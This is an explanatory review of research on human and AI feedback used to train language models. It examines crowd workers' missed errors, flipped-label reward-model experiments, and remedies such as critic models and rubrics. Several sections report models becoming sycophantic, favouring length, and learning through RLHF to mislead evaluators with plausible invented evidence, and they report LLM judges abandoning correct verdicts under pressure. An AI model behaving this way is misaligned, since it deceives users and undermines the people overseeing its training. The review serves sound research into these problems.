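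| Choices used for training | Wrong, β = 1 | Short, β = 1 | Wrong, β = 5 | Short, β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers' | 42% | 35% | 14% | 4% |
| Experts' | 20% | 34% | under 0.1% | 2% |

Training on the crowd workers' choices would still make this model more accurate, because the workers slightly preferred correct responses. But it would remove errors more slowly than it removed short answers.

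The outcome is worse when the model can't write an answer that is both long and correct. Suppose it can write only 50 accurate words in answer to a question, and anything it added would be made up. If it initially gives the short correct answer and the long wrong one equally often, then at β = 5, training on the crowd workers' choices would make it give the long wrong answer 83% of the time. With the experts' choices, it would give the long wrong answer 2% of the time.

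The example assumes that a reward model would reproduce the ratings exactly. A real reward model can penalize a false claim only if it can tell that the claim is false. Length is easy to detect, so the model might favor length even more than the ratings do. The experts' −0.79 is also uncertain, because it is based on a 137-point gap that could be due to chance. The ratings also don't show whether extra words would keep earning a reward beyond 100 words.

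### Training on flipped labels

Wu, who also ran the experiment in which workers overlooked swapped choices, tested how bad choices affect training. He took 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, randomly reversed the recorded choice in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models on the results. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards.

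Wu then tested the reward models on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed. Accuracy is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response that the original worker chose. The margin is how much higher that score is on average. According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halves when 16% of the labels are flipped, and the larger model's halves at 33%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

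Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If workers prefer response A with probability P, and someone flips a random fraction f of the labels, the recorded preference for A becomes

P′ = f + (1 − 2f) × P

If P is 73% and f is 30%, P′ is 59%. The reward gap between the responses shrinks from 1 to about 0.37, but A's reward is still higher, and accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward. A smaller gap isn't harmful in itself, because developers can rescale it.

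A developer who monitors only accuracy could overlook a serious fault in the data. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found it months after the dataset's release, and only by inspecting the data by hand.

Wu infers from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong before he corrupted the data. That estimate may be too low, because if both groups judge equally well, each would be wrong about 24% of the time.

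Which labels Wu flipped also mattered. When he reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward models lost nearly all their signal. The smaller model then disagreed with the version trained on unflipped labels on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the largest margins. Wu argues that workers' mistakes on close calls are therefore especially damaging.

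That result is surprising, because Bradley-Terry training makes the largest corrections where the reward model's prediction is furthest from the label. A reversed label on a clear pair should therefore do more damage than one on a close pair. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most to learning, but he doesn't test this. And his evidence that weak preferences are easier to manipulate comes from language models acting as judges, not from his human participants.

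As the labels got worse, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Wu's main text reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39 with 50% flipped, but 0.39 is a rank correlation, unlike the earlier figures. On the original measure, the correlation at 50% was 0.15. The rank correlation still shows that a reward model trained on pure noise tends to order responses by length. Flipping half the labels erased the workers' preferences, so this tendency must come from the model or the training method.

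Finally, Wu tested whether the corrupted reward models could still pick good responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest from samples of 1 to 64 candidates. Wu then scored these picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. When that model also did the picking, choosing the best of 64 raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and at 50% the picks scored no better than responses chosen at random.

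The corrupted models' own scores rose as they had more candidates to choose from, which Wu describes as an illusion of improvement. But this happens with any scoring method, because the highest of 64 scores is almost always higher than the first. The comparison also favors the original reward model, because it scored its own picks.

### Why random flips are a poor stand-in

Randomly flipping labels has the same effect as workers clicking at random: it weakens a preference without reversing it. Workers who overlook errors and choose by length are biased in the same direction, so more data doesn't cancel the bias. Wu's accuracy test couldn't detect such a bias, because the test labels come from the same group of workers as the training labels. If those workers favor long responses, a reward model that also favors them gets a higher accuracy score. The reward model used as the standard for picking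 responses can't detect the bias either. To imitate missed errors more closely, an experiment would flip the label only when the rejected response was both longer and less accurate.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

One shared bias that researchers have studied in detail is a preference for responses that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by confirming a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether people's choices encourage it.

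In one study, GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made workers more likely to choose a response. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers therefore favored both truthful responses and those that agreed with the user, preferences that conflict only when the user is wrong.

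Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers chose between a response that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. The workers could not use the internet or other ways of checking facts. They mostly chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible.

This experiment mainly shows that people have trouble recognizing falsehoods, not that they enjoy flattery. The workers weren't the users who held the false belief, so agreeing with it didn't flatter them. The falsehoods were also unusually persuasive. Each was the response that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 written by a model.

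The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, had similar trouble. It scored the response that agreed with a misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, though this partly reflects a preference for explanations. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the most plausible misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

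Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with users, generated 4,096 responses to each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best. For the most plausible misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth made the selection. The reward model's selection therefore made the responses more truthful, but by less than half as much as a perfect judge's would have.

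Actual training had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise texts that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But it was already sycophantic before this training, so human choices can't be the only cause of its sycophancy.

### When a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a bias in people's choices makes a model more sycophantic. They consider pairs of responses in which one agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects the user. For each pair, they convert the share of people who prefer agreement into log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), then average these values across pairs. If the average is positive and the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, agreement earns a higher average reward than correction, and a little optimization makes the model agree more often.

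The reward a model learns can favor correcting mistakes even when most workers prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose that 55% of workers choose agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or −0.11, so the reward favors correction. The same math applies to other kinds of error, so workers who miss most errors but firmly reject the blatant ones may still teach a model to be more accurate overall.

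The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistaken user before training. If it did so in a fraction p of its responses, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), so training does little to amplify an error that the model almost never makes.

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on about 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

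The theory therefore predicted the direction of the change. But the experiment started from reward models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that human choices caused the 30–40%. A reward model might also favor a false answer because it lacks the information to identify the right one.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that human choices broadly reward flattery. It used a language model to grade how strongly responses agreed with users and whether each user's claim was valid. The study covered Anthropic's dataset, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a collection of judgments from people in five countries. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

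| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's crowd workers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's dataset, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the problem is limited to particular combinations of claims, users and instructions. They point out that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model that agreement is good in general.

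The study improves on Sharma's analysis of the same Anthropic data by separating warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement, but unlike Sharma's, its figures don't adjust for length, clarity or other differences between the responses. The main results also give no separate figure for invalid factual claims, the category that would show most directly whether judges reward factual errors.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may be strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception. Arena's +23.4 fits this idea, since its voters ask their own questions. But Anthropic's workers also wrote their own side of the conversation, and their figure was only +3.4.

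### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Training could also make errors harder for people to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after its RLHF training.

One task used multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 evaluators, hired through Upwork, were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. In the other task, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

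The researchers trained one question-answering model with a reward model built from earlier judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Before → after training | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programs |
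| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up being wrong more than half the time.

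Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Three minutes is far too short to read a 5,000-token passage, which has roughly 3,750 words and would take an average reader about 16 minutes. The evaluators had to search for evidence or rely on the model's argument, and after training the arguments were more consistent and supported by more plausible invented evidence. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Hosking and colleagues also have tentative evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, which could make errors harder to spot in ordinary responses.

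### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems in the question-answering task. During training, the program cut each passage so short that they estimate 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passage. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

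They then reran the version with the Arena reward, using a newer model and showing the whole passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. They didn't rerun the version with the task-specific reward or repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

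Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the online forum LessWrong. They said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long texts either. They also argued that many companies lack the computing power to train models on long passages.

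Their first point is reasonable. A reward model that can't see the passage resembles a crowd worker who never looks anything up. But that doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that answers, since a developer would normally want that model to read it. The human evaluation still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but it isn't good evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

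The rerun doesn't fairly represent crowdsourced feedback either, because the reward model had help that few crowd workers get. According to the prompts published on LessWrong, the researchers told it to decide whether the answer was correct and marked which quotations really appeared in the passage.

Together, the two versions suggest that missed errors do the most damage when the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, because persuasive falsehoods are then the easiest way to earn a reward. If the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it, training can improve accuracy even with imperfect judges. Similarly, in the worked example, crowd workers' choices reduce errors when a long correct answer is available, but encourage the model to make things up when it doesn't know enough to write one.

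### How far this resembles companies' own labeling

Several of these findings come from real company data, since Wu, Sharma and Bhattacharjee all used Anthropic's dataset. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected the workers who produced it to do much fact-checking. Anthropic trained the Claude 2 reward model partly on those data, but it used human choices only for helpfulness and AI judgments for harmlessness, so even in 2023 crowd workers supplied only part of the training signal.

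OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT had more support than most crowd workers in these studies. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) describes a group of 40, hired through Upwork and Scale AI. It quotes OpenAI as saying that the company trained them at the start, wrote detailed instructions for each task and worked closely with them throughout. Such labelers can ask what to do about a claim they can't verify, which someone who judges 14 pairs on Mechanical Turk usually can't do.

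OpenAI selected its labelers mainly for skills other than catching errors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that many prompts could be sensitive, so the company wanted people who would notice and respond to sensitive content. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. Only one of its tests, which compared candidates' rankings of responses with the researchers' own, could have favored people who catch factual errors, and only if the researchers had caught those errors themselves.

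Wen's evaluators had three to ten minutes and a bonus for being right, while Wen and colleagues suggest that people who give public feedback may spend only about a minute. Real labelers with less time, or with questions outside their field, would probably miss more errors than Wen's evaluators did, and specialists who can look things up would probably miss fewer.

For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding correctness directly. Shapira and colleagues give unit tests for code and automatic proof checkers as examples. But no program can reliably check the whole answer when people ask for advice, explanations or most everyday facts. Wu and Aji's experiment used these kinds of question.

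Replacing crowd workers with LLM judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias, because someone has to tell the judge what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make an LLM judge favor sycophantic responses, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with a value emphasized agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it. When they picked values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

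## What has been tried to get better judgments

Researchers have screened workers, hired experts, added sources and warnings, provided AI assistance and replaced people with language models. Each remedy addresses some possible causes of missed errors better than others. For example, an attention check can remove a worker who isn't reading, but it doesn't help an attentive worker who doesn't know how many electors there are.

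### Screening and pay

Attention checks are meant to catch careless workers, but they often catch very few. *Fakes of Varying Shades*, the experiment with a general warning, recruited 507 Prolific participants and kept 419. It excluded only three people for failing its two attention checks, which told participants which answer to select. It excluded another 25 for finishing in under eight minutes, about half the median time, and 49 for sharing a location with someone else, which can mean that one person is using several accounts.

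People who pass an attention check may still not check facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) excluded 12 of 320 Prolific participants, nine of them for failing an attention check. Half of the answers came with links to sources, but 189 of the 308 remaining participants never opened a link.

Hidden items with known answers are a better test than attention checks. If a researcher plants false statements among the real items, a worker who reads everything but checks nothing will do badly. However, the researcher can't tell whether a worker missed an error because of satisficing or inability. Hidden items also take more work to prepare than attention checks, since somebody has to write each false statement and confirm that it is false.

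Better pay addresses satisficing only if it covers the time workers spend checking. Kim's participants earned a fixed $3.75, almost $15 an hour at the median pace, so they had no financial reason to stop and read a source. Even a bonus for being right doesn't guarantee good judgments. Wen's evaluators earned one and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers about long passages.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

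Some workers use a language model to do the task for them. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro asked 161 Prolific workers to summarize scientific abstracts. Using a classifier trained on summaries by people and by OpenAI's models, they estimated that about a third of the workers' summaries came from a language model. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had pasted in text and 9% of the rest. It had no information about pasting, so this difference supports the estimate.

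In a second study, 720 workers did the same task under nine combinations of preventive measures. With no measures, estimated use of language models was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use them and showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. This comparison is imprecise because each combination had only about 80 workers. Across the whole experiment, three of the four measures had a statistically significant effect, and the exception was asking workers to use their own words.

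Asking workers afterwards whether they used a chatbot is unreliable. In one group, 31 workers had finished implausibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's website, so they had almost certainly used one. Only 11 of them admitted it.

These figures don't carry over directly to preference data. A chatbot can save workers the effort of writing a summary, but a worker comparing two responses can finish with one click. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro still expect chatbot use to spread to other tasks, including multiple-choice ones. Showing text as an image is also less of an obstacle now that chatbots can read images.

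Workers who use a chatbot might make some better choices, because it could catch a wrong date that they would have missed. But the developer would be paying for a person's judgment and getting a language model's, without knowing which model the worker used or what they asked it.

### Experts miss errors too

Experts should be most useful where crowd workers lack the knowledge to recognize an error. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with people's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help one another. The programmers failed to recognize the incorrect answers 39% of the time. They rated only 56 pairs, so that figure has a standard error of at least 6 percentage points.

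Carelessness doesn't explain this result well. All 12 programmers tested code from at least one answer, and seven said they had looked up unfamiliar terms. They often missed errors they could have found only by running the code or reading long documentation. Seven said ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in it, but with only 12 participants they could have detected only a strong one.

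As a group, the programmers noticed a difference in quality. They preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them clearly more correct. Kabir and colleagues find it surprising that 77% of the ChatGPT answers the programmers preferred were wrong, but how surprising this is depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers in the comparison were wrong.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave a harder task to people with more specialized knowledge. They recruited PhD-level researchers, each with at least one first-author paper in the relevant field. The specialists proposed research questions, and AI systems wrote long reports to answer them. Each specialist then checked claims from the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. One in five of these was true, and the rest contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and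 effect or a missing qualification.

The specialists knew they had to pass hidden tests to get full pay, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They could call a claim supported, inconclusive or contradicted. If both "inconclusive" and "contradicted" counted as catching an error, someone who never answered "supported" would have scored 80%.

Under the same assumption, the specialists caught between 51% and 76% of the planted errors. The lower figure, (60.8 − 20)/80, applies if they judged all the true claims correctly, which would have contributed 20 points to their score. The higher figure, 60.8/80, applies if they judged all the true claims incorrectly. Lack of time probably explains much of what they missed, since Huang and colleagues selected 40 claims from each report and say that a single claim can take hours to verify.

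The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence from an AI system. When the system's verdict on a claim differed from the current one, it supplied evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the current verdict. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%, so the specialists caught at least 89% of the planted errors.

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are more reliable as auditors than as unaided labelers. That is plausible, but the rise in accuracy doesn't show how much the experts contributed. Someone who accepted every objection from a good AI system would also have improved, and the experts got to revisit disputed claims several times.

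### Sources and warnings

Supplying evidence makes answers easier to check, which should help judges who put in only as much effort as they need to, as well as those who don't know the answer. To test this, Kim's experiment asked each participant eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from Theta, a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both.

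The last column below is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

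Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources were more useful, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Participants agreed with Theta's right answers more often than its wrong ones only when it gave sources, and even then they did little better than chance. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so people would probably do better on ordinary questions.

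The sources might have helped more if more participants had opened them. When Theta was wrong and participants opened a link, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when links were available but they opened none. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Participants who opened them still got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

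Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, then gave about 213 million out of 430 million, which is just under half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. So some people noticed the contradictions, but participants still accepted most of these answers, which they could have rejected without opening a link.

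Links in a response can make it look more reliable than it is, and Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. A company collecting preference data could give its judges independent evidence instead of relying on the model's links, so that adding links alone wouldn't raise a response's score.

A warning is easier to provide than evidence, but it only reminds people to be careful. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, participants rated the accuracy of true and false answers from 1 to 5. The true answer to one question was that the sun looks white from space. In the version with a minor falsehood, the sun looked pale violet, and in the version with a major falsehood, it was neon green and its color was "a closely guarded secret of space agencies". Some participants saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

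| Average accuracy rating | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| With the warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers without making people more suspicious of true ones. But the effect was small, and the average rating for minor falsehoods stayed above the middle of the scale. Each participant judged only 18 answers, so the study didn't test whether a warning keeps working on someone who judges hundreds.

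Even without the warning, these participants distinguished true answers from false ones much better than Wu and Aji's crowd workers did. They had to rate the accuracy of a single answer, which focuses attention on the facts. Talk of secrets and revelations may also have made them suspicious of the major falsehoods, even if they didn't know the sun's actual color.

### Help from language models

OpenAI has tested whether a language model can help its contractors find mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to quote parts of an answer and explain what was wrong with them. To create test cases, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and recorded what they had changed. Other contractors then reviewed the code. These reviewers belonged to the group that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of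 five years' experience with Python, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs. Some contractors apparently stopped looking too early, even though they spent far longer on each answer than crowd workers usually do.

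The language models also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems. A longer list will include more real bugs partly by chance. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some of them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of unaided contractors and contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own.

McAleese and colleagues then applied CriticGPT to answers in ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

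The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it reported problems in half of the answers and the rest were fine, the rate for all answers would be 12%, still twice as high as without critiques. But if it reported problems in only a quarter of them, the rate would be 6%, the same as without critiques. Some critiques may also have persuaded contractors to mark down good answers.

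The researchers didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted judgments would make fewer errors, because that would have cost too much. They acknowledge that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own, which could harm training even if the critics remove some human biases.

Wrong advice from a language model is a particular risk with crowd workers. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers whether statements were true, with and without a language model's verdicts and explanations. Workers who saw the model's output tended to overestimate how truthful the statements were, and wrong verdicts misled them. They reported less confidence in the mistakes they made by relying on the model, so sending low-confidence judgments to a second person might help.

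The type of assistance also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and an explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence, which spared them the tedious part of the check and left the decision to them.

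Jain and colleagues also got better results by combining human and AI ratings than from either alone. A later study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller gain. It compared more than 420 Prolific workers with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks ranging from factual questions to detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's 68.9%. The workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best rule for choosing between their answers was right 69.3% of the time, or on about four more questions than the model alone.

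The researchers also showed workers the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, for questions on which the model was least confident. On 122 of these, the workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost exactly the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. This kind of help makes people more accurate mainly by bringing their answers closer to the model's, so it does little to help them catch the model's mistakes.

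### Language models instead of people

If people add so little, a developer might leave them out. In the same 2026 study, GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of short factual questions correctly, while the workers' majority answer was correct for 81.7%. A judge who knows the answer has a clear advantage in finding errors in a response, though answering a question is a different task.

LLM judges also have biases. The two 2023 models that Wu and Aji tested as judges agreed with each other far more than with the experts. Both penalized bad grammar more than serious factual errors, so their agreement may partly reflect shared biases. Asking separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language improved GPT-4's judgments but not the crowd's.

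Wu, whose participants overlooked swapped choices, ran a similar test on 15 language models. Each model judged 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu then falsely told the model, in a calm tone, that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

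Those rates are far below the 91% of swaps that Prolific workers let pass, but the models had an easier task. Their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the workers couldn't look back. When Wu had the models first state their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Only four of the 15 models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, and six still almost never accepted it, although the abstract describes a jump of this size as if it were typical.

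Pressure had a much larger effect. In another version of the test, Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen but pressed it to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Most of the models Wu tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are small or outdated by current standards.

The results matter mainly when a judge has to respond to objections, because in ordinary automated labeling a program records the first verdict and nobody disputes it. Huang and colleagues tried an AI auditor in place of their specialists and report that it settled disputes successfully. But an auditor that gives in to pressure could replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

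An LLM judge can also search for evidence instead of relying on what it learned in training. Huang's system reads the whole report, searches the web, generates detailed questions about the documents it finds, and gives a verdict with reasons. On the team's collection of claims, it was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than an existing research tool that the team had adapted for fact-checking. That comparison may favor Huang's system, because AI systems of this kind proposed many of the corrections to the verdicts used as the right answers.

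### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring answers to a question. Huang and colleagues cite two evaluations from 2025 that use experts' rubrics to score research reports. Developers can also have an LLM judge apply a rubric and use the score as a reward in training.

For the question about US presidential elections, a rubric might award 4 points for the total of 538 electors, 4 for the 270 needed to win and 2 for explaining how the system works. The short correct response would score 8 out of 10, and the long response with both numbers wrong would score at most 2. The rubric's writer has to look up the numbers only once, and the judge can then check each response against them without already knowing them.

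The rubric's author still has to decide how much each part matters. With 1 point for each number and 8 for the explanation, the wrong response would win by 8 to 2. An author also can't anticipate every error. Under either set of weights, a response loses no points for the false claim that the model searched a government website. If the author gets the total wrong, every correct response loses points, whereas a crowd worker's mistake affects only one comparison.

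A program can replace a human judge when a math problem has a known answer or when code can be run against tests. The reward is then only as good as the tests people choose. For instance, after training with Wen's two easy tests, evaluators found the model's wrong programs harder to catch.

Huang and colleagues point out that automatic citation checks miss claims without a citation and can approve a claim whose source is outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. Someone who knows the field may still have to judge whether the source is credible. For everyday advice, such as how to deal with stress, someone also has to decide how much a fuller answer is worth if one of its facts is wrong.
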